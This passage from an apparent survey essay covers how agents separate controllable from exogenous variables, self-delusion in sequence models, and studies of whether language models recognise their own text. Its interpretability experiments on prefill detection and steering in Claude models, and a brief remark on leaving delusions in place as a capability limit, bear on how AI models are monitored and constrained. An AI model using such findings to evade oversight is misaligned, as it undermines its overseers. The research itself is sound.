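The division helps most when there are many rectangles or the robot takes up little of the image, as the thin arm in Reacher does. In a clean scene, it somewhat reduces performance. Performance on Push-T was even better with two rectangles than with none. Byrd and colleagues suspect this is because the training forces both parts of the code to carry information, so when a scene contains nothing exogenous, some useful information ends up in the part that the planner ignores.

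They also found that success on the cube task didn't change when they hid the whole scene or turned the camera away from the robot, because the planner needed only the code of the goal image. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model perceives its robot well, and the cube task was the only one on which Ivashkov and colleagues' model clearly beat its rival. On another task, where the planner did need to see the arm, Byrd and colleagues' model got within 3 centimetres of the goal 53 per cent of the time with 16 rectangles in view, compared with 38 per cent for the undivided model and 36 per cent for LeWorldModel.

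Some applications also need to know which action controls which variable. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, use the example of a desk lamp with one switch for power and one for colour. Their method compares each action with the null action by dividing one probability by the other:

P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, ∅)

Every variable that the action does not affect has the same probability in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. For the power switch, only the lamp's power remains in the ratio. An encoder can provably recover each controllable variable separately under conditions that include two requirements: every variable has an action that makes it change differently than it would on its own, and the solution ties each action to at most one variable. The method recovered the variables from images in three simple simulated worlds.

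### Why recorded behaviour can mislead

Ivashkov and colleagues point out that if a policy is biased, some uncontrollable things may vary along with its actions, and the encoder may keep them. The lamp robot overestimated its lamp's effect for the same reason when its timer turned the lamp on at sunrise. If the timer turned the lamp on at dusk, the robot would underestimate the effect. If the sunlight falls by 20 as the lamp adds 30, the reading rises by 10, so the lamp seems to add only 10. If the sunlight falls by 30, the reading doesn't change, and the robot might conclude that it has no control over the light.

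If the robot has a second sensor facing the street, where the lights also come on at dusk, the street reading jumps every time the robot turns on its lamp, while the room reading hardly moves. A method that selects readings that change with the action will pick the street sensor.

Tossing a coin to decide whether to turn on the lamp corrects both mistakes, as it did at sunrise. The room reading rises by 10 on evenings with the lamp and falls by 20 on evenings without it, a difference of 30. The street lights come on in both cases, so the difference for the street sensor is zero.

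Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, describe the same problem in equations. A hidden signal C drives both the action, a = C + noise, and an irrelevant reading, d = C + noise. The action in turn drives a controllable reading, s′ = βa + noise. Suppose C has a variance of 1, β is 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.01 in a and d and 1 in s′. The action then correlates at 0.99 with the irrelevant reading and only 0.71 with the reading it controls. More data would only make these estimates more precise. Setting the action at random makes it independent of C, so its correlation with d drops to zero.

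### Interventional Boundary Discovery

Liu and colleagues turn this into a test for agents with many sensors, which they call Interventional Boundary Discovery. They say that reading i lies within the agent's sphere of influence if

P(oᵢ at time t + h | do(aₜ = u)) ≠ P(oᵢ at time t + h)

for at least one component of the action, one value u and one delay h of at least one step. In other words, setting the action must change how likely the reading's later values are. A reading that merely varies along with the action, as the street sensor's does, fails this test.

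The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent 80 times for 200 steps with a simple probe policy, which moves the joints in smooth waves and responds weakly to the state. Then run it another 80 times from the same range of starting points, drawing every action uniformly at random. Together these take 2 × 80 × 200 = 32,000 steps.
2. For each reading and each run, calculate the average size of the change over 1 step, over 5 steps and over 10 steps. The longer gaps catch effects that take time to appear.
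3. For each reading and each gap, compare the 80 averages from the probe runs with the 80 from the random runs. A Welch t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the actions had no effect.
4. Each reading now has three p-values. Take the smallest and multiply it by three (the Bonferroni correction), because three tests give chance three opportunities to produce a small value.
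5. Correct for the number of readings with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and keep the readings that pass.

The last step matters because an agent may have dozens of irrelevant readings. With 50 of them and a threshold of 5 per cent, about two or three would pass by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank r with 0.05 × r/d, where d is the number of readings. It finds the largest r whose p-value meets its threshold and keeps every reading from rank 1 to rank r. With 74 readings, the threshold is about 0.0007 at rank 1 and 0.0135 at rank 20. Under standard statistical assumptions, this limits the expected share of irrelevant readings among those kept to 5 per cent.

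Each reading passes or fails the test, and the agent then learns its task from the readings that passed. The test takes two to three minutes on one processor core. It adds 32,000 steps to the 300,000 that Liu and colleagues use to train each agent.

They tried it on six simulated bodies, adding 6, 50 or 100 irrelevant readings to the original ones. Some of the added readings had the same spread and rhythm as real joint readings, and others drifted upwards during each run, as rewards tend to. The table shows average scores over five training runs. The last column is for an agent that received only the original readings.

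| Body and number of irrelevant readings | All readings | Readings that passed | Original readings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 50 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Cheetah, 6 | 508 | 429 | 472 |
| Cheetah, 50 | 113 | 479 | 472 |
| Walker, 50 | 902 | 792 | 785 |
| Walker, 100 | 414 | 842 | 785 |
| Finger (spinning an object), 50 | 365 | 587 | 775 |

On the walker with 50 irrelevant readings, the agent that used every reading did better than the filtered agent. The test had missed about 14 per cent of the walker's real readings, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the agent given exactly the original readings did no better. The extra readings may not have hurt much because the walker has 24 real ones. Reacher has only six, and 50 extra readings ruined the agent's performance there. The difference on the walker may also be luck, since scores in the filtered runs had a standard deviation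 of 112.

Liu and colleagues also adapted a multi-step inverse model to select readings, and set the number it would keep. On Reacher, two of the six readings it selected were irrelevant, and the agent scored 28. They then added a hidden signal that influenced both the probe policy's actions and 12 irrelevant readings. On the walker, the inverse model kept an average of 8.4 of those 12, while the randomised test kept 0.2. This is the clearest evidence for randomising, but the hidden signal put the inverse model at a disadvantage by violating its requirement that the policy's actions not depend on exogenous variables.

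Because the test measures only the size of changes, it misses a reading if an action raises its average level without making it fluctuate more or less. When Liu and colleagues added six such readings to each of three bodies, the standard version found at most 7 per cent of them. A version that also compared average levels found them all, but it also raised a few more false alarms in ordinary cases.

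The lamp robot also needs more than a yes or no. Its only light sensor would pass the test because the lamp affects it, but the reading would still combine light from the lamp and the sun. Liu and colleagues found that a reading passes even when only about 5 per cent of its variation comes from the agent, so the robot would still have to measure the size of its effect. Taking 16,000 random actions is also harmless in a simulator but could damage a real robot or anything near it. Someone choosing between the methods might therefore use random actions with a simulator and separate sensors, and an inverse model for images or recordings, after checking what influenced the recorded actions.

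### Outside facts that matter

Every method so far treats exogenous information as irrelevant, but an agent often needs it. A driver has to obey a traffic light without being able to change it. A robot that must keep a room bright while using little power needs to know how much sunlight there is before it decides whether to turn on the lamp. If it measures sunlight with a sensor at the window, Liu and colleagues' test will correctly find that the lamp doesn't affect that sensor, and the robot will lose the reading. Their experiments couldn't reveal this problem because none of the readings they added affected the reward.

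Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, used a simple world to isolate the problem. The agent saw a 12-by-12-pixel image with a small patch in one corner that was either on or off. The patch changed at random, like a coin toss, and the agent's actions had no effect on it. The agent earned a reward only if its action matched the patch. The rest of the image showed a pattern that changed predictably.

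Pendharkar trained the same network with different objectives while it acted at random, then tested whether a simple classifier could recover the patch from the network's code. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| What the network learned to do | Accuracy for the patch |
|---|---|
| Predict the next code | 51% |
| Predict the next code, given the action | 52% |
| Predict the next code and favour what the agent controls | 52% |
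| Predict the next code and infer the action | 52% |
| Reproduce the image | 100% |
| Predict the next code, with reward labels | 100% |

Encoding the patch didn't help with the prediction objectives because the patch was unpredictable, or with the action-based ones because the agent couldn't change it. More capacity made little difference. Enlarging the code from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised accuracy from 51 to 56 per cent for the network that only predicted the next code. Training a network to reproduce the image preserved the patch, along with every irrelevant detail. Only the network with reward labels kept the patch and dropped features that didn't affect the reward.

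Recording rewards for only 2 per cent of the steps raised accuracy to 77 per cent, just above the 75 per cent that Pendharkar counts as retaining the feature. The worlds were tiny and artificial, with three training runs per result, so the study shows that this failure can happen but not how often it happens in practice.

An inverse model could keep the patch if the policy that gathered the data responded to it, because the actions would then carry information about it. But Lamb and colleagues' proof rules this out by requiring a policy that ignores exogenous variables. A policy that responds to them can help the model keep a fact the agent needs, but it can also make a street light seem controllable. A designer can avoid this conflict by using the controllable variables to work out what the agent did, and using the reward to choose the information for its decisions.

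Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, keep the exogenous variables and model them separately. In one of their examples, an operator releases water from a reservoir to meet demand without letting it overflow. If l is the water level, q the natural inflow and a the amount released, then

l′ = l + q − a

The operator controls the level but not the inflow, which depends on the weather. Unlike Efroni and colleagues' ducks, the inflow affects the controllable part of the world, and a good decision depends on both the level and the inflow.

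Maran and colleagues assume that the agent already knows how its actions change the level, so it has to learn only how the inflow behaves. Because its actions do not affect the inflow, the agent can learn this whatever it does. Their algorithm therefore does not need the bonus for trying unfamiliar actions that standard methods use to make an agent explore.

They measure the benefit by regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best possible policy. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, K the number of episodes, A the number of actions, and Sₑ and S𝒸 the numbers of exogenous and controllable states. Ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less over many episodes, regret is guaranteed to stay within a limit that grows as H²√(Sₑ S𝒸 A K) for a standard method and H²√(Sₑ K) for theirs. With 100 possible water levels and 10 possible releases, their limit is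 about 32 times smaller (√1,000). They also prove that no algorithm can keep regret from depending on the number of exogenous states.

These savings depend on knowing in advance which variables are exogenous, and some variables are only partly so. Evaporation from a reservoir with sloping sides depends on the water level, so the operator's releases slightly affect the net inflow. Similarly, large traders' orders move the price, although Maran and colleagues cite earlier work that, under mild assumptions, accounts for this by changing the reward function.

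## Treating one's own outputs as actions and not as evidence

The timer misled the lamp robot because the hour of the day influenced both the robot's actions and its readings. An agent that learns by copying an expert can make a related mistake even if its records describe the expert perfectly, but only after it starts to act for itself.

Many AI systems are sequence models, which learn to copy recorded sequences by predicting the next item, such as the next word of a text or the next move in a game. The same model can generate a sequence by repeatedly picking an item according to its predictions and adding it to the sequence. Each item in a recorded sequence came from someone else, who may have known things that the model can't see, so the item is evidence about those things. An item that the model picked itself looks the same but isn't evidence about them, because the model picked it without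 knowing them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the term self-delusion for the error of treating one's own action as evidence about a fact the action was not based on.

In one imagined example, a fast-food assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The menu has tacos instead, so the customer corrects the assistant, and it agrees. When asked again, it still answers cheeseburgers. The assistant picked a plausible sentence without seeing any menu, but once that sentence is part of the conversation, the assistant gives it as much weight as a statement from someone who has read the menu.

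### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Let Θ be the box with the prize and A the box that gets opened. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. The expert opens box 1 in half of the recordings and box 2 in the other half, and always finds the prize, so no recording shows a frog.

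Suppose the model watches the expert open box 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. The probability of finding the prize is then

P(prize | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

This is correct, because the expert never misses.

When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, and the expert opened each box half the time, so it picks at random. If it picks box 1 and treats its own choice like the expert's, the same calculation applies, and it predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have predicted with the same certainty that the prize was there.

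The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The model chose without knowing Θ, so it was equally likely to pick box 1 wherever the prize was. Call that probability q:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between evidence and action with a farmer's sprinkler. A farmer who finds the sprinkler on can infer something about the season, because the season normally influences when it runs. If the farmer turned it on by hand, he can't infer anything about the season from the fact that it is on.

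The delusion doesn't affect the model's first choice, but it can lead to a worse second choice. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the player may pay 10 to look inside the chosen box and switch if it holds the frog. Looking raises the expected winnings from 50 to 90 after the fee. A deluded model won't pay, because it already assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the chosen box.

The recordings alone don't show which calculation is right. Suppose a host waits to see which box the player chooses and then puts the prize in it. The recordings would be identical, but choosing a box would determine where the prize is, and the correct answer after an intervention would be 1. Choosing the right calculation requires knowing or assuming whether the prize was placed before or after the choice.

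### What to keep and what to drop

The same correction works for any hidden fact θ, action a and outcome o. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Someone informed acted: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The model acted: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that an informed expert would take the action if θ were true. The model should use this factor when the expert acts and drop it when the model itself acts. It should keep the last factor in both cases, because an outcome is evidence regardless of who caused it. That factor also includes the action, because what a frog in the box implies depends on which box was opened.

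Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A somewhat unreliable expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best starts by giving each a 20 per cent chance. The two formulas give these probabilities that the machine it tries first is the best one:

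| Result of the first try | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | 82% | 43% |
| It doesn't pay | 33% | 8% |

A model that counts its own choice of a machine as evidence gains confidence in that machine even when it doesn't pay, because an expert's choice favours a machine over any given rival by 6 to 1, while a failure to pay counts against it by only 3 to 1. Ortega and colleagues ran a version that counted its own choices as evidence and one that didn't, three times each for 20 rounds. The first settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. The second explored more, and in the last five rounds of its three runs it picked the best machine 14 times out of 15. Three runs only illustrate the effect, but the odds explain why the first version gets stuck.

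Engineers who design controllers rarely make the mistake of treating a controller's own actions as evidence. They treat an action as a setting to choose, not as a random quantity to explain, so the likelihood of the action, P(a | θ), never enters their calculations. The term does appear with sequence models, because they handle actions and observations in the same way, as items in one stream.

Ortega and colleagues compare the intervention to an animal's efference copy. Both mechanisms mark something as the agent's own, but they discard different things. The electric fish cancels the effect of its discharge and keeps the rest of the input, whereas the model keeps the effect of its action, because it can learn from that effect, and discards only the inference that the action was well informed.

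### When the problem disappears

If the model's observations show where the prize is, its choice can't give false evidence about the location, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same answer. The same holds approximately when the observations soon reveal whatever the expert knew. A model that imitates a driver may be safe if the camera shows everything the driver reacted to. The delusion does the most harm when the observations are ambiguous and the model has no way to gather more.

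*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from language models. Someone asks who wrote a research paper, and the model, which doesn't know, guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so in the training text a name is good evidence of who the author was. The model therefore continues as though Maxwell were known to be the author. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model's predictions about what people write are already right.

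### Teaching with an expert present

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that teaches the model to treat its own actions as interventions. The expert knows the hidden fact and stays available while the model plays. At each step, the model gives a probability for every action the expert might take, then draws its own action from those probabilities. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the model receives a penalty:

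penalty = −log P(the expert's action)

The game continues from the model's action, and the expert's action is discarded. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the penalty depends on what the expert would have done in the model's place. For observations they use factual teaching, in which the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to what actually happened.

Suppose the prize stays in the same box for two rounds. When the model opens box 1, it finds a frog half the time, so factual teaching moves its predicted probability of a frog towards ½. In the second round, the expert names box 2 whenever the model found a frog in box 1 in the first round. The model learns from this to switch boxes after finding a frog. It could not learn this from the expert's own games, because they contain no frogs. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model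 trained this way until it stops improving will treat its past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence.

Even unlimited recordings can't replace the expert. If the model picks box 1 in a game where the recorded expert picked box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer could switch to a recording that starts with box 1, but in all of those the prize was in box 1, so the model would again find a prize every time. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what was hidden.

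Conversation adds a further difficulty because either party might produce any given word. The model has to learn what each word implies when the user writes it and what it implies when the model writes it. For three items with two possible values each, distinguishing who wrote each item raises the number of possible histories from 2³ = 8 to 4³ = 64.

### Training on the model's own results

Douglas and colleagues show that further training can remove the delusion without an expert. The model plays, the environment responds, and the developers train the model on the record. In the prize-or-frog game, half of the new records contain a frog, because the model's choices didn't depend on where the prize was. Ordinary prediction from these records therefore gives a frog a probability of ½, the same as treating the model's choice as an intervention.

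This works only if the true outcome is recorded. Ortega and colleagues warn that feeding a language model's own text back into its training data will merely confirm the model's delusions. If the fast-food assistant's answers enter the data without the customer's corrections, retraining makes the assistant more likely to answer "cheeseburger".

To test the method, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, while the other five had random ones that only the experts knew. Experts flip only the switches that are wrong, so in their games the lock opens without retries. The model learned to set the first ten switches. It could only guess the other five, but after flipping some of them it predicted that the lock would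 open.

The researchers then trained the model further on its own games, marking those where the lock stayed shut as failures. They measured delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. A model certain of success when the true chance was one in four would have a divergence of 1.386.

| Training | Delusion | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
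| Expert games, then its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

The further training made the forecasts much more accurate but hardly improved the play. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the other five once tries 6 of their 32 possible settings, and so opens the lock about 19 per cent of the time. The retrained model did no better than that, so it had apparently not learned to keep trying. But the comparison with random play shows that expert recordings are worth starting from, since a model learns most of the task from them, even if it also learns the delusion.

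An agent can make a similar error about its own future actions. Developers often steer a sequence model by placing the desired result at the start of the sequence, so that the model predicts the moves of players who got that result. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, 1 in 4 starts with a heart and wins, while 1 in 8 plays three diamonds. A model asked to win therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. After a first diamond it would have picked two more and won, but its first move reflects how rarely other players do that. Douglas and colleagues call this error predictor-policy incoherence.

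Retraining the model on its own wins also corrects this. In this game, each round doubles the odds that the model starts with a diamond, so the probability of doing so rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that with enough rounds the model reaches a best possible policy, if it initially has some chance of taking every action.

They tested this on noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. After two rounds of retraining, the average score of a model asked to win rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. Their measure of incoherence fell after the first round but rose after the second, ending above its starting value when the model moved first and below it when the model moved second. The proof is consistent with this rise because it shows coherence only in the limit.

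Developers already train language models on their own outputs to turn them into assistants. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may help partly by reducing delusions, though they tested only toy games. They also suggest that developers might leave some delusions in place to limit what a powerful model can do. That would be a fragile safeguard, since later training on the model's own results could remove it.

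### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves something close to the claim that an agent that does well in many different conditions must know the difference between seeing and doing. In the paper's set-up, an agent observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on both. If someone first changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable or altering it with some probability, they tell the agent what the change was.

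If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, its decisions determine an approximate model. This model may omit weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem applies to almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, for example ones that make a variable change how much the payoff varies but never its average.

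The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. An example from Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, can be adapted to the boxes. Suppose one of two hosts hides the prize. The first puts it in box 1 70 per cent of the time, and the second only 10 per cent. An experimenter announces that the first host is on duty, and that with probability 1 − q someone will move the prize to box 2. Box 1 then wins with probability 0.7q and box 2 with probability 1 − 0.7q. An optimal agent switches boxes when these are equal, at q = 5/7, and an observer who sees the switch can work out the 0.7. Repeating the test with the second host gives a different probability, so the observer learns that the choice of host affects where the prize goes.

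"Must have learned" therefore means an observer could recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. The theorem doesn't show that the agent explicitly stores the model or consults it.

### What this leaves open about the agent itself

We can conclude even less from the theorem about an agent's model of itself, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Opening a box fits this assumption because the prize stays where it is, but turning on a lamp to brighten a room does not. In the tasks they cover, the agent doesn't change the environment, so it never has to tell its own changes there from outside ones. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) points out that this assumption excludes many real applications.

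In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the result to agents that do affect their environment. The algorithm in their earlier workshop paper, though, requires advance knowledge of how the decision affects the variables it acts on directly. For an agent that controls a lawn sprinkler, the algorithm can work out from the agent's behaviour how the month affects rain, but it has to be given the effects of the sprinkler and rain on the grass.

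In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem, which shows that if an agent can reliably achieve goals with many steps, its choices do reveal how likely each action is to lead to each next state. This is the information in a forward model. Suppose a lamp's switch works 70 per cent of the time. Before pressing it ten times, a robot must commit to making the lamp light either more than k times or at most k times. A capable robot chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more, and the point where its choice changes reveals roughly how reliable the switch is. Longer goals give more precise estimates. For a switch that works half the time and an agent that succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.03 for goals with 501. Agents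 that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model.

This theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, in which case self-delusion doesn't arise. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) examines agents that see only part of it. To do well on a suitable range of prediction tasks, such an agent must remember enough to distinguish histories that call for different predictions. But its good performance no longer guarantees that an observer can recover how its actions change the hidden state. Even when the agent sees everything, Nayebi has to assume that choosing an action is an intervention in order to interpret the recovered model causally, and so assumes the distinction that a deluded model fails to make.

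Richens and Everitt's theorem does not rule out self-delusion either, because it concerns a single decision and the delusion starts only after one. In the prize-or-frog game, a deluded model and a sound one both pick their first box at random, so a tester could not tell them apart by their first choices, however many the tester observed. The tester would need to add a second decision that depends on what the model expects after its first pick, such as whether to pay for a look inside the box.

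## Checking whether a language model recognises its own words

To avoid self-delusion, a model has to distinguish the items in its record that it chose from the rest. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on text that others wrote, gives a language model no practice at this. The model's predictions never change what it reads next, so learning what its own outputs look like or lead to would not improve them. Once developers deploy the model as an assistant, every token (a word or part of a word) it writes becomes part of its input, along with users' messages, web pages and tool results.

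G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, suggest that post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, may change this. Post-training usually trains the model only on the assistant's side of a conversation, and often rewards good results instead of accurate prediction. G. and Lindsey looked for two kinds of recognition. Recognition is implicit if the model processes its own text differently from other text, and explicit if the model answers correctly when asked who wrote the text.

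### Less uncertainty about its own text

G. and Lindsey measured implicit recognition by entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every possible next token, and p is the probability the model gives each one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and six give 1.79.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. The gap may only mean that web pages are harder to predict, so G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the result can't come from one model writing more predictably than the rest. The result also held when G. and Lindsey told all five models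 to write as a pirate.

The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. It grew with model size, and at about 70 billion parameters a model's entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on its own text. To see when the effect appears in training, G. and Lindsey tested four successive versions of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, each on its own text.

| Latest training stage | Entropy on own text, in the assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, elsewhere |
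|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about the same as on others' text | about the same |
| Imitating example replies | lower | higher |
| Learning from preferences between replies | lower | lower |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | lower still | lower still |

Llama's pretrained version showed no gap either, but this is weaker evidence because the "own" answers it read came from the post-trained version. The OLMo result is also surprising because the model began to treat its own text differently before any stage that trained it on what it was currently writing. Imitation and preference training both use a fixed collection of replies.

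A possible explanation starts from surprise, S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. Suppose a model expects "coffee" with probability 0.7, "tea" with 0.2 and "water" with 0.1. Its entropy, H, is 0.80 nats. The surprise is 0.36 if "coffee" appears, 1.61 for "tea" and 2.30 for "water". If the model draws the word from its own probabilities, the surprise averages 0.80, so S − H averages zero. If someone else picks the word, the average can be higher or lower. S − H is thus much like a comparator's residual, though its value for a single word is weak evidence of who chose that word.

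G. and Lindsey tested how a model responds to this difference. They kept the preceding text fixed, added one token, and measured the new entropy H′. The results roughly followed a line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The slope a was similar with and without post-training. The constant β was near zero when either version read web text, but strongly negative when the post-trained version was in a chat. In a chat, the post-trained version became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

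They also found a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, that tracked the surprise of the latest token. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise end of this pattern raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them the other way lowered it. A similar pattern tracked entropy itself, but pushing the activations along it changed the output by only about 0.04 nats in a chat.

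"Recognition" may be too strong a word for this. A model's own text contains few surprises for it, which makes its next predictions more certain, and post-training amplifies the effect. All of this can happen without the model representing itself as the author. G. and Lindsey say that they don't know how the model distinguishes its own text, and that surprise may be only part of the answer.

### What changes an explicit answer

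A post-trained model tends to settle on a topic before it writes. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it named fewer different foods than its pretrained version did. They then added a prefill, which is text placed in the model's turn for it to continue from. After the prefill "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened in all eight subjects they tried, and the pretrained model showed the reverse.

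Next, G. and Lindsey told the model there was an even chance that someone else had written the start of its answer, and asked whether someone had. A language model stores numbers for each token it has read and uses them as it writes. To find out what the model's verdict depended on, they replaced the stored numbers for "think of a food" with those for "describe haggis" and left the answer unchanged.

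If the model had freely chosen some other food, this change could make it report a prefill that had not happened. The change produced such false reports in all eight subjects, though not at every point where it was tried. If the answer did begin with a prefill about haggis, the change made the model accept the prefill. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99. The change lowered it to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

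The change worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report. G. and Lindsey also split the change into two parts. The part along the surprise and entropy patterns had no effect on the verdict, and the rest had the full effect. So the explicit report does not rely on the surprise signal that influences the model's uncertainty.

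The stored numbers can be interpreted as the model's intention to write about a certain topic, but they also contain information about the question. If a model has stored a request to describe haggis and the answer is about apples, it could infer from the mismatch that someone had interfered, without using any intention of its own.

### Planting the word "bread"

An experiment in Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, is less open to this objection because it leaves the question unchanged. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 typically replied that it was an accident.

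Lindsey then recorded the activations when a prompt asked the model to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that roughly stands for "bread". Lindsey added this pattern to the activations while the model read the sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often and made up reasons why bread had come to mind. People made a similar mistake in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment with the shared mouse.

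Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the pattern for the prefilled word reduced denials more than adding the pattern for a random other word. Adding the right pattern only after the prefill did not have a similar effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the pattern had overwritten it. Denials fell most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and less or not at all in older Claude models. Lindsey used one form of prompt and warns that abilities like this are unreliable.

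This resembles a comparator because the model computes something before the word appears, compares it with the actual word, and classifies the word as not its own if they don't match. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads, the parts of the network that look up information from earlier tokens, may make this comparison.

But the electric fish's comparator removes the predicted part of its input, whereas the model still processes the whole word and only its answer about whether it wrote the word changes. The fish also makes the comparison after every discharge, while G. and Lindsey's late changes suggest that the model makes it when someone asks.

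Unlike the fish, a language model doesn't have to translate a command into a sensation, because the token it writes is the token it reads. But it has no exact copy of its command either, because the network produces only probabilities and a separate step draws a token at random from them. If the model in the example above drew "water", the token would match its prediction poorly, and the model might classify it as someone else's. It would probably classify "coffee" as its own even if someone else had written it.

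### Texts with no conversation around them

A model can compare a word with its own earlier state only if it still has access to that state. Many studies instead show a model a text without its original context and ask whether the model wrote it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes models' ability to recognise their own text as contested, citing two studies that found better-than-chance recognition and one that found consistent failure.

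*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, failed to recognise their own writing. Each model read 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500, with equal numbers from all ten. When asked whether they had written each text, the models were right on average 82 per cent of the time for the short texts and 72 per cent for the long ones, but always answering no would have been right 90 per cent of the time. When they had to choose the author from a list of the ten models, they were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

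GLM-4.5 identified nearly half of all texts as its own, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 identified almost none as theirs. On the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40 per cent of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often treated good writing as a sign that a text came from one of these two families.

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reveal. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had small models summarise news articles, then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to separate that model's summaries from those of journalists. They scored the classifier by how often it would rank a random summary by the model above a random human one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was over 99 per cent, whether or not the model was also given the article and the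 request. A score based only on how predictable each summary was to the model was also over 99 per cent when the model was given the article and the request, but fell to 48 per cent, about chance, when it wasn't.

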